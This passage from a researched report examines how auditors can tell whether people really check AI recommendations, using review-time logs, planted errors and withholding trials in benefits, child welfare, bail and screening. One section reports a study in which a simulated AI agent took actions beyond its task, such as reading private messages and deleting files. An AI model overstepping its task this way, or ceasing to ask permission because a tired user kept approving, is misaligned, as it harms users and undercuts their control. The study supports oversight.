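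Meanwhile, legislators have made the reviewer's duties more explicit. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Medicare Advantage rules also require a physician or other professional with relevant expertise to review a case before the plan denies care as medically unnecessary. In 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers they could use an algorithm to predict the length of a patient's stay, but could not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

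These rules require the reviewer to consider the individual patient. They set no minimum review time, but in some cases a log could show that she had no time to consider the patient.

### Judges who approve warrants in three minutes

Very quick approvals are also common where no AI is involved. In Utah, police apply for search warrants electronically, and judges review the applications on screen. *Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 33,000 of these applications from three years. Judges eventually approved 98 percent of them, and the median review took three minutes. They opened, read and approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds. After accounting for the length and complexity of the applications, the researchers concluded that judges had probably not read many of them carefully or in full.

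Warrant reviews were already short before the electronic system. Richard Van Duizend and colleagues observed 84 warrant proceedings for a study published in 1985, and the median proceeding lasted two minutes and twelve seconds.

The 98 percent approval rate understates how often the judges intervened. They turned back nearly 7 percent of applications on first submission, and police later got most of those approved. An auditor who counted only final refusals would miss more than two thirds of the judges' interventions. Police may also decide not to submit weak applications because they expect a judge to refuse them.

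Utah's judges disagree with the study's conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026). One of the study's findings gives them some support. Judges with longer tenure reviewed applications faster, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell, and so did former defence lawyers, who might be expected to be especially critical of police applications. The researchers suggest that defence work may have taught these judges which flaws to look for. Other judges may have become careless with experience, and review times alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

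The study gives a rough baseline for AI-assisted review. If reviewers took a median of three minutes to approve AI recommendations, they would do no worse than these judges do unaided, though three minutes is a low standard for a decision to search someone's home. Cigna's reported average is 1.2 seconds, or 1/150 of that time.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published a much graver allegation. Israeli intelligence officers told them that a system called Lavender had marked thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.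 The 20-second figure is the officers' own estimate, which is weaker evidence than logged review times would be.

### What a time stamp can prove

A short review time can rule out a full reading. If an officer in the benefits office had a file open for 20 seconds, and nobody could read it in less than 90, she did not read all of it in that time. A longer time, such as 20 minutes, doesn't show that she read it, because she may have left the file open while doing something else.

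An auditor first needs a realistic minimum time for reading a file. She could ask experienced officers to read sample files as fast as they can while still understanding them well enough to answer questions, and use the fastest times. Suppose the minimum is 90 seconds and, according to the log, officers confirmed 700 of the 2,000 refusals in less time than that. Then at least 35 percent of the refusals went out without a full reading, and the auditor can't yet tell whether officers fully read the files for the other 1,300.

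The minimum review time should vary with the type of case. An officer can read one line of an application, see that the applicant lives outside the district, and properly refuse it. A single minimum for all files would make that refusal look like neglect.

Average review times can mislead because they include time when a file is open but nobody is reading it. If an officer spends 30 seconds on each of nine files and leaves the tenth open for an hour over lunch, her average is almost six and a half minutes. The median, 30 seconds, describes her work much better. Idle time can only lengthen a recorded review, which is one reason to take a very low average seriously.

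Other habits make the recorded time too short. An officer who read 40 files during the afternoon and signed them all at five o'clock would appear to have decided 40 cases in a few seconds. The auditor needs to know when the officer opened each file as well as when she signed it. If the log shows no earlier openings and she had no paper copies, the batch is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. When the log records only a total time for the batch, the auditor can still compare it with the minimum time needed to read one file. If a batch of 50 took 60 seconds and each file takes at least 90 seconds to read, the officer cannot have read even one in that time.

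Prior familiarity with a case has a similar effect. A judge who returned a warrant application on Monday because of one missing fact can reasonably approve the corrected version on Tuesday in under a minute. An officer may also know an applicant from last year's claim or from a phone call that morning. An auditor can account for this by adding up all the time the officer spent on the case and by looking separately at cases that were new to her. General experience is different because, although it may help an officer find the important page sooner, she still has to read what this applicant wrote on it.

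The capacity check avoids most of these problems because it doesn't use the log. Suppose the benefits office assigns two officers to review refusals for one hour a day each, 220 days a year, which gives them 440 hours. Reading 2,000 files at 20 minutes each would take 667 hours, so they could fully review at most 66 percent of them. If the office says its officers read every file, it has to account for the 227-hour shortfall.

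Passing the check is weak evidence on its own that people kept decision authority. At half an hour per case and six hours a day, UnitedHealth's 122 medical directors could review about 366,000 cases in a year of 250 working days. An auditor should first ask how many cases were referred to them, because the company's court filing does not give that number. The coordinators might also have been under pressure to follow the prediction, even if they had plenty of time.

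Review time also becomes a less reliable measure once reviewers know it is being tracked. If the benefits office announced that every review must last at least eight minutes, officers with too many files could open several at once and wait. The log would then probably show many reviews lasting just over eight minutes, whereas honest reading would produce a wider spread because thick files take longer than thin ones. An auditor should get the old logs before she announces what she is looking for. She can also check whether the extra time changed any decisions. If the median review rises from one minute to nine while the switch rate stays at 90 percent, the officers are either waiting for the required time to pass or reading the files without feeling free to act on them.

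## Allegheny County's faulty risk scores and tests with planted errors

Review times can show that a person had no chance to check an AI output, but they cannot show that she would have caught a mistake. A more direct test is to see what she does when the output is wrong. This test happened by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, when a software fault caused wrong risk scores to be displayed to child welfare workers. An auditor can also run it on purpose with *planted errors*, which are outputs she knows are wrong and adds to a reviewer's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. The auditor stops these errors before they take effect.

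### How the county used its score

When someone reports suspected child neglect to Allegheny County's hotline, call workers recommend whether to investigate the family. They have the caller's account and can look up hundreds of items of county data about the people involved, such as earlier reports and criminal records. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) has also given them a risk score from 1 to 20.

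*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a first version of the tool with two statistical models. One estimated the chance that a child would end up in care outside the home, and the other the chance of another report. The tool converted each estimate into a score and displayed the highest score any child in the family received from either model.

If a child's score for out-of-home care was 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still decide not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval. They didn't need that approval to investigate a case with a low score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that 29.3 percent of the children in cases where staff had a choice had this label.

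### What staff did with wrong scores

The county later discovered that some of the tool's inputs were wrong. Live database queries had returned zero where the records contained other values, so the tool could have scored a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. People's roles in a case also changed as it developed, which caused smaller mismatches. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or nearly correct.

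De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one shown on screen. They used records from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that the county had to investigate by law and families it was already investigating, which left 11,802 reports. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whether that score was right or wrong.

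| What the screen displayed | Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 | The score was correct or too high | About 30% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | The score was too low | Almost 60% |
| The mandatory label | All cases with the label | 66% |
| The mandatory label | The label was a mistake | 57% |

Staff who ignored the tool would have produced a similar pattern, so the researchers also checked whether the tool had changed their decisions. The county investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after August 2016, but it chose different ones. Among families whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. Staff therefore seem to have used the scores without depending on them.

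When staff investigated families whose displayed scores of 11 to 15 were too low, the county opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15 percent of the time for other investigated families with the same displayed scores.

This is good evidence that staff acted on information of their own, but weaker evidence that they could recognise a wrong score. A worker who heard an alarming account on the phone would have recommended an investigation whether the screen showed 12 or 19, even if she never suspected that the 12 was wrong. The fault was also unusually easy to correct for, because the county's data system still displayed the records that the tool had counted as zero. If a model instead gives too much weight to accurate data, checking the records will not reveal the error.

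Inflated scores were harder to catch. Outside the highest range, staff investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They investigated 57 percent of the families who were given a mandatory label by mistake. Some of those families would have been investigated without the label, and some had a correct score just below 18, so we can't tell how many investigations the mistake caused.

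The study also found that among families who should have had the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score the screen displayed, even when the score for out-of-home care was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the low scores had no effect on these cases, but they also credit the tool with the rise from 58 to 71 percent. If high scores made staff investigate more, we would expect them to investigate less when a high score was missing. One possible explanation is that the families with the largest errors were also the ones whose records worried staff most, because the fault could only erase a history that a family had.

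### What the workers said later

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors about five years after the launch. The staff's accounts help explain how they could override a wrong score. In one case they overrode a high score that seemed to come mainly from a father's record, because they knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. They also discounted high scores when they believed separated parents were repeatedly reporting each other.

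The same interviews suggest that staff did not always feel free to disagree. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Nobody knew of a fixed limit, but several thought they had overridden too often in some months, and some said they occasionally went along with the tool against their own judgement. Each override also required a written explanation. Staff who used these explanations to criticise a score said the replies mostly explained why the score was right, and some had stopped offering criticism. They believed they now disagreed with the tool less than before.

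De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that experience from before the tool helped staff in 2016 and 2017. By the time of the interviews, only seven of the 13 said they had ever done the job without it, so we can't assume the same fault would do as little harm today.

The county may have had better evidence in its own files. According to Cheng and colleagues, a call worker recorded her recommendation before running the tool, then passed the report to a supervisor. If so, the county has thousands of unaided recommendations and could calculate a switch rate for its supervisors, who make the final decision. But Kawakami and colleagues describe workers who had the score when they made their recommendation. An auditor would have to check the time stamps to see which order staff followed.

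The county has also changed what staff see. When a household with a child under 16 scores 18 to 20, the screen now displays "high-risk protocol" instead of a number and preselects an investigation, according to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). When the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, it displays "low-risk protocol" and preselects no investigation. Supervisors can change either choice, and the department says they regularly do. The summary cites the fault study as a sign that staff do not rely on the tool too much, but that study covers a period when a low score preselected nothing, so it cannot show how staff would treat a wrong low score now.

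Public radio station WESA (2023) carried a report that several people had filed civil rights complaints about the tool in autumn 2022. The county still uses it, according to its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Newer evidence from elsewhere suggests that child welfare workers can remain fairly independent of such scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones, but seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the tool gave too much weight to the past and did not account for context. We can't tell from this whether they disagreed in the right cases.

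### Fictional threats in real luggage

Allegheny's test was possible only because the county happened to discover an accident and was willing to disclose it. Airports have deliberately run such tests for decades. Most security screeners will never see a bomb in a passenger's bag, so their ordinary work gives almost no evidence of whether they would notice one.

In *threat image projection*, software occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports a threat, the software shows her a message that it was fictional and records a catch. If she lets the bag pass, it shows her a message that she missed a threat and records a miss. The test puts nobody in danger, because the weapon exists only on the screen and she can examine the bag again without the projection.

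An auditor in the hypothetical benefits office could use this method with closed applications that a panel of experienced officers has agreed to grant. She would change the AI recommendation to a refusal and put the files into the ordinary queue. If an officer confirmed one of these refusals, the auditor would record a miss and the software would stop the refusal letter.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

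An officer could catch every planted error by reversing every refusal, so a test also has to measure how often she leaves correct outputs alone. Psychologists call the share of errors that she catches the *hit rate*, and the share of correct outputs that she wrongly rejects the *false-alarm rate*. How well she can tell the two kinds of output apart is her *sensitivity*, usually written d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

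Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1 and 98 percent about 2. A d′ of zero means that she rejects wrong and correct outputs equally often. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate alone.)

The table gives invented results for four officers. Each receives 100 planted errors and 1,000 refusals that a panel has found to be correct.

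| Officer | Planted errors caught | Correct refusals reversed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses most refusals | 90 | 850 | 0.2 |
| Reads the files and acts on what she finds | 80 | 20 | 2.9 |
| Reads the files but fears her appraisal | 42 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Does not open the files | 2 | 20 | 0 |

The first officer catches the most errors but is nearly useless as a check. The third catches about half as many as the second but is just as good at telling right refusals from wrong ones. She differs only in needing much stronger evidence before she acts. An auditor who counted only the errors caught might send her for training she does not need.

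d′ is imprecise when false alarms are very rare. If the third officer had wrongly reversed two refusals instead of one, her d′ would have fallen to 2.7. The formula also assumes that the evidence for errors and for correct outputs follows bell curves of the same width, which is at best roughly true of benefit files.

By this measure, the Allegheny staff do not look especially good at spotting mistaken mandatory labels. They rejected 43 percent of the mistaken labels and 34 percent of all labels. If a fifth of the labels were mistaken (an invented share), staff rejected about 32 percent of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 0.3. But the correct score is only another prediction, and a family that should have scored 17 may still need an investigation. A low d′ is therefore much less worrying here than in a test where a panel has established the right answer.

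### Why people miss rare errors

Planted errors also change how often reviewers encounter errors. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool, such as a hammer. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything learn to stop looking sooner and come to expect that nothing is there.

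As an AI system improves, its remaining errors may therefore become harder to catch. A test with many plants will also probably overstate how many errors reviewers usually catch. If the benefits office's 2,000 refusals contain 20 real errors, the error rate is 1 percent. If an auditor adds 200 plants, it rises to 10 percent. If officers behaved like the people in Wolfe's experiment, they would catch 84 percent of errors during the audit but only 70 percent in an ordinary year. An auditor can reduce this problem by spreading fewer plants over a longer period, but she then has to wait longer for a reliable hit rate.

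Reading a benefit application differs from searching a picture, so the effect may be smaller or larger for applications. Some of the misses may come from haste instead of poor attention. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous answer. An office could easily copy this by holding each refusal for an hour so that the officer can reverse it.

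### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) planted errors in the mammography experiment that the EU's data protection supervisor cites. The 27 radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each image, on the standard scale from clearly harmless to probably cancerous, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

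When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group did so about 20 percent of the time, the middle group 25 percent and the most experienced 46 percent.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to how AI affects cancer screening, because 12 of its 50 suggestions were wrong by design. Trials with working systems have had better results. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists with AI support found 29 percent more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with no significant rise in false positives. These results don't show that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, because radiologists could get them by following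 a system that is usually right. Wolfe's findings suggest that the system's rare mistakes would be particularly easy to miss.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Reviewers increasingly have to approve actions instead of recommendations. An *AI agent* carries out a task on someone's behalf through actions such as sending emails, making payments or deleting files, and may ask permission before each step. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this arrangement in a preregistered experiment, meaning Yan recorded the planned analysis before collecting the data.

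The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Eleven of the agent's 18 scripted actions were necessary for the task. The other seven were in effect planted errors that went beyond the task, such as reading the user's private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They faced actions that went beyond the task 238 times and approved 96 of them, or 40.3 percent.

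Yan reports this figure together with the share of necessary actions that went ahead, 94.1 percent in this group, because a person could stop every harmful action by blocking all actions. The hit rate was about 60 percent and the false-alarm rate about 6 percent, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.8. Participants could often tell the two kinds of action apart, but they were a weak safeguard because they let through about two in five unauthorised actions. More than a third of the agent's actions in the test were unauthorised. Such actions would presumably be rarer in ordinary use, and people might miss more of them.

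However, an action can go beyond the task without being wrong. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not ask for but many travellers would welcome. The approval rate falls to 32 percent if that action is excluded. Only seven participants let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants also had nothing of their own at stake, and they spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

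Another 35 participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an action outside the task, they approved it 66.8 percent of the time. Yan cannot say why this rate was so much higher, partly because these people were asked only about actions their own rules neither allowed nor forbade.

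Some of these approvals contradicted the participants' earlier answers. Before the simulation, participants had judged examples of the agent's actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to an action later faced a request for it, and in 24 of those cases (43 percent) that person approved it. This figure resembles a switch rate, although the earlier answer was about an example rather than a decision with the details on the screen. Yet participants in every group reported a strong sense of control.

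Software practitioners who use AI agents face similar requests all day. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and surveyed another 115. How closely they examined a request depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, how much time they had and what the action could damage. They were more cautious about sensitive data and destructive commands than about small, contained changes. Many relied on limits they had set in advance, or reviewed the finished work instead of each step.

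Approving a step without reading it closely is therefore not always negligent. A developer who works on a copy of the code and inspects the result before using it can approve small steps this way and still decide what happens. This reasoning fails when the action is irreversible or when time pressure also cuts short the later review. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may reflect fatigue. An agent that learns from such approvals to stop asking would be treating a tired user's habit as a standing rule.

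### Objections to planting errors

The most serious objection is that a planted error could harm someone. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomised field trial of the kind of fault they studied would not be ethically feasible. This seems to rule out planting errors in live cases. An auditor who lowered the score of a newly reported child would not yet know whether the child was in danger, so she would not know which decisions to stop. Using closed cases avoids this problem, as long as the software reliably blocks every payment, letter or visit that might follow.

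Closed cases still take up reviewers' time. The Allegheny hotline makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, so five planted cases a day would add about 6 percent to the work. If that delays urgent reports, the auditor should pay for extra staff or run the test in a simulation. A simulation puts nobody at risk, but people may be more careless, or more careful, when they know it isn't real.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the plants. An old application used as a plant might have outdated forms or an address in a street that no longer exists, and airport screeners can memorise the threat images if the library is small. An auditor can test for this by telling reviewers afterwards that some files were plants and asking them to guess which. If they guess much better than chance, the hit rate partly measures their skill at spotting tests. The auditor also has to keep the plants secret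 from supervisors who might warn their staff.

Hiding the whole programme from the officers would be unfair. Airport screeners know that fictional threats appear, and an office can likewise tell officers that it plants errors without saying when. Officers will probably then read more carefully, which improves the safeguard if the planting is permanent. But their extra care would distort the results of a one-month audit, because they may relax once the auditor leaves.

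Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Auditors need to be sure that a planted output is wrong, so they tend to choose clear cases, such as a refusal for missing documents when the documents are in the file. Real mistakes often involve ambiguous evidence, or a rule that officers misunderstand and the system misapplies in the same way. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons and explosives past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, even though images of threats had been projected onto screeners' X-ray screens for years. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint and not just the X-ray screening, but people who want to hide something can also come up with methods that a library of images doesn't include.

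An auditor can make planted errors more realistic by copying errors found on appeal, and she can vary how hard they are to spot. Easy errors are still useful as what process tracing calls a hoop test. An officer who misses an easy error cannot have been checking properly, but one who catches it may still miss subtler errors.

Even realistic errors planted on an officer's screen cannot test the filter that closes applications before any officer sees them. To test the filter, the auditor would have to submit complete, valid applications from fictional people through the ordinary online form and count how many reach an officer.

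## Dane County's bail experiment and the effect of seeing a recommendation

Planted errors show whether a reviewer catches clear mistakes. They reveal less about how she treats ordinary recommendations, many of which nobody can call right or wrong. An auditor can measure the influence of ordinary recommendations with a *withholding trial*, which shows reviewers the AI output in some randomly chosen cases and hides it in the rest. The hidden cases show what reviewers decide on their own, which Poland's job centres never recorded. Researchers from Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran such a trial with judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019.

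### Printouts for even-numbered cases

When police in Dane County arrest someone and keep them in custody, a judge soon decides the terms of their release before trial. (The county calls this official a commissioner, but most of the studies say "judge".) The judge can accept a *signature bond*, which is a signed promise to return to court, or demand *cash bail*, a deposit paid before release. This choice does not determine who stays in jail, because some people pay the deposit and leave, and some with signature bonds remain because, for example, immigration authorities want them held.

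The tool in the trial was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use. It uses the person's age and eight items from their charges and criminal history, but not their race or gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk that the person will miss a court date, another for the risk that they will commit a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for a raised risk of a new violent crime. A formula that the county chose turns the scores into a recommendation on bail and supervision, which the judge is free to ignore.

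*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial worked. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and prosecutors could not see the numbers in advance. Staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The researchers therefore know what the recommendation would have been in the cases where the judge did not see it, and most of the analysis below depends on this.

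The paper, published in 2023 in a journal of the Royal Statistical Society, covers the first 12 months of the trial and follows each person for a year. It counts only a person's first arrest in the period, which leaves 1,891 cases. About 29 percent of these people missed a court date, 28 percent were linked to a new crime and 6 percent to a violent one. Judges saw the printout in 948 cases but not in the other 943, and they gave signature bonds to 705 people in each group.

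### The effect of showing the output

The basic result of a withholding trial is a subtraction:

effect of showing the output = rate of a decision when the output is shown − rate when it is hidden

In Dane County, judges set cash bail in 243 of the 948 cases with a printout (25.6 percent) and 238 of the 943 without one (25.2 percent). The difference is 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Imai and colleagues concluded that the assessment had little overall impact on the judges' decisions.

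The same subtraction can distinguish two of the benefits offices that have identical approval records. Suppose an auditor takes the 2,000 files for which the system recommends refusal and hides the recommendation in a random half. Officers in the matched office would refuse about 98 percent of applicants whether or not they saw the recommendation, so the effect of seeing it is zero. Officers in the penalised office think 400 of the 2,000 recommendations are wrong. They would refuse 80 percent of applicants without seeing the recommendation and 98 percent when they see it, so the effect is 18 percentage points. The auditor can measure this without asking officers for their opinions, which matters in an office where people are afraid to give them.

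The effect is harder to interpret in the office where officers confirm recommendations without reading the files. When the recommendation is hidden, they have nothing to confirm and must read the file. If they then refuse 85 percent, the effect is 13 points, but this compares confirming unread files with reading them, which the office does not normally do. Like a switch rate, the effect also does not show whether officers were persuaded by the recommendation or afraid to go against it.

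### Shifts that cancel out

Recommendations can considerably influence decisions even when their average effect is near zero. Suppose the benefits office runs a trial with 400 files and hides the recommendation in half of them. Each half has 100 files with a recommended refusal and 100 with a recommended grant.

| Recommendation | Refused when hidden | Refused when shown | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
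| Refuse (100 files in each half) | 60 | 75 | +15 points |
| Grant (100 files in each half) | 20 | 5 | −15 points |
| All files (200 in each half) | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Officers refused 40 percent of applicants with or without the system, but showing officers the recommendations changed the result for at least 30 of 200 people. Fifteen lost a benefit and 15 gained one.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Dane County. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the judges' decisions separately for each recommendation.

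| Recommendation | Cash bail when hidden | Cash bail when shown | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | −3.4 points |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | +8.3 points |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

Judges who saw the printout moved towards its recommendation in both directions. The first shift could be due to chance, and the second is barely statistically significant. The combined result is stronger evidence, because judges agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, with a standard error of 2 points.

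The full data later supported this reading. The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, judges gave signature bonds to 45 percent when they had the printout and 58 percent when they didn't. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

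An average can also stay the same while decisions become more alike. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) published interim results as *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, and found that the type and amount of bail varied less in cases with a printout. The researchers called this change strong and the shift towards the recommendations mild. An auditor who compared only average bail would have missed the reduced variation.

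The average effect is more informative where reviewers and the system disagree mostly in one direction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from a sister trial in four Utah counties, where judges were much harsher than the assessment. Judges who did not see the assessment set cash bail against its recommendation in 53 percent of all cases, and released people without cash bail against its recommendation in only 5 percent. With few disagreements in the other direction to offset the change, the share of people released without cash bail rose from about 18 to 24 percent when judges saw the assessment. In Dane County the assessment was usually harsher than the judges when they disagreed, but both kinds of disagreement were common.

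### How many decisions changed

The 8.3 points in the table are the share of decisions that the printout changed only if seeing a recommendation never pushes a judge away from it. This has to be assumed, because no judge decided the same case both with and without the printout. Under that assumption, the printout changed about 28 of the 335 decisions where it recommended cash bail and 21 of the 613 where it recommended a signature bond, for a total of 49 out of 948, or 5 percent.

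The same assumption gives a switch rate. Based on the cases where the recommendation was hidden, judges who were shown it would have disagreed with about 281 recommendations on their own. They departed from 232, so they followed the recommendation in about 49 of 281 disagreements, or 17 percent. With sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 5 to 30 percent. Even 30 percent is far below the penalised office's 90 percent.

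Without the assumption, the printout could have changed the decision in anywhere from 8 to 95 percent of cases. Some judges might react against a recommendation of cash bail. In the extreme case, everyone who would have got bail without the printout gets a signature bond with it, and everyone who gets bail with the printout would not have got it otherwise. The rates of 43 and 52 percent would then add up to changes in 95 percent of cases.

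The top of that range is implausible, but smaller reversals are quite likely. The printout lists the criminal history behind the scores, and a judge who sees that a recommendation of bail rests largely on court dates missed years ago might release a person she would otherwise have held. To narrow the range, an auditor can compare smaller groups of similar cases, or ask judges in a sample of cases to record a decision before they see the printout. The first needs many more cases, and the second brings back the problems of asking judges.

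### Whether judges decided better

Accuracy has to be tested separately from control. This is difficult because outcomes are missing for some of the people who matter most to that test. If a judge sets cash bail, nobody finds out how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) is the latest version of the paper and was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2025. It compares decisions made by the judge alone, by the judge with the assessment, and by the assessment alone. It defines two mistakes. A *false negative* is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime, according to the records. A *false positive* is cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature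 bond.

Researchers can count the false negatives directly. They cannot count the false positives, but randomisation lets them work out how the number changes. The share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, in which case the researchers see the good outcome, or cash bail, in which case they don't. So if the visible part is one point larger in one group, the invisible part must be one point smaller:

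change in false positives = good outcomes on signature bonds when hidden − good outcomes on signature bonds when shown

In the 2023 paper's data, 494 of 943 people (52.4 percent) got a signature bond and had no new crime on record when the printout was hidden, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1 percent) when judges saw it. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell by 1.1 points, from 22.4 to 21.3 percent. Total mistakes fell by about 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant change in accuracy.

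### Comparing the judge with the assessment alone

The third arrangement, in which the assessment decides, is harder to evaluate because no court in the trial used it. Replacing the judge with the assessment would change only the decisions on which they disagree. In the half of cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge accepted a signature bond from 195 people for whom the assessment recommended cash bail, and their outcomes on that bond are known. The judge set cash bail for another 89 people for whom the assessment recommended a signature bond, so their outcomes on a signature bond are not known.

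Suppose 60 of the 195 committed a new crime (an invented figure). Following the recommendations would have corrected those 60 mistakes and made 135 new ones, a net increase of 75. If none of the 89 would have committed a new crime, following the recommendations would also have corrected 89 mistakes, for a net decrease of 14 across both groups. If all 89 would have committed one, the net increase would be 164. So the error rate of the assessment alone would be between 1.5 points below the judge's and 17.4 points above it. Ben-Michael and colleagues use data from both halves of the trial to narrow this kind of range as much as possible.

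They found that the assessment alone would have produced more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did, without significantly reducing false negatives (releases followed by a new crime). The judge alone does better if an unnecessary demand for bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better, and the assessment alone did not do better at any weighting they tried.

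The researchers also gave the nine facts to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too was harsher than the judges and recommended more unnecessary bail. This is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Llama 3 also had much less information than the judges, who could read a police affidavit and hear from lawyers about the person's job and family.

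These results come from about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. The definition of a mistake is also open to objection, because it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would commit the same crime on bail. Danser and colleagues estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of arrested people, so much of this "correct" bail would have prevented nothing. They suggest two reasons why the printout changed decisions but had no significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness: bail changes few people's behaviour, and the scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well.

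In the Utah paper, Imai and colleagues also consider what would have happened if the judge had decided differently. This requires assuming that they know every fact that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. That assumption would be doubtful in Dane County, where lawyers spoke at the hearing, but it is more plausible in Utah, where judges decided from paper files that the researchers obtained. Whether the assessment improved Utah's decisions depended heavily on how harmful one considers cash bail itself. Decisions made with the assessment were more lenient, so they look better if cash bail is more harmful.

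Dane County's judges kept their authority. When they saw a recommendation of cash bail, they still gave a signature bond 48 percent of the time. Whether they were right to override the recommendation depends on the tool. Following every recommendation from this one would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

### Kentucky's judges over time

Dane County's trial measures a recommendation's average influence over the whole trial, but that influence can change over time. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and made the assessments mandatory in 2011. The Intercept (2020), citing the economist Megan Stevenson's study *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. More than half of that gain was gone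 by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

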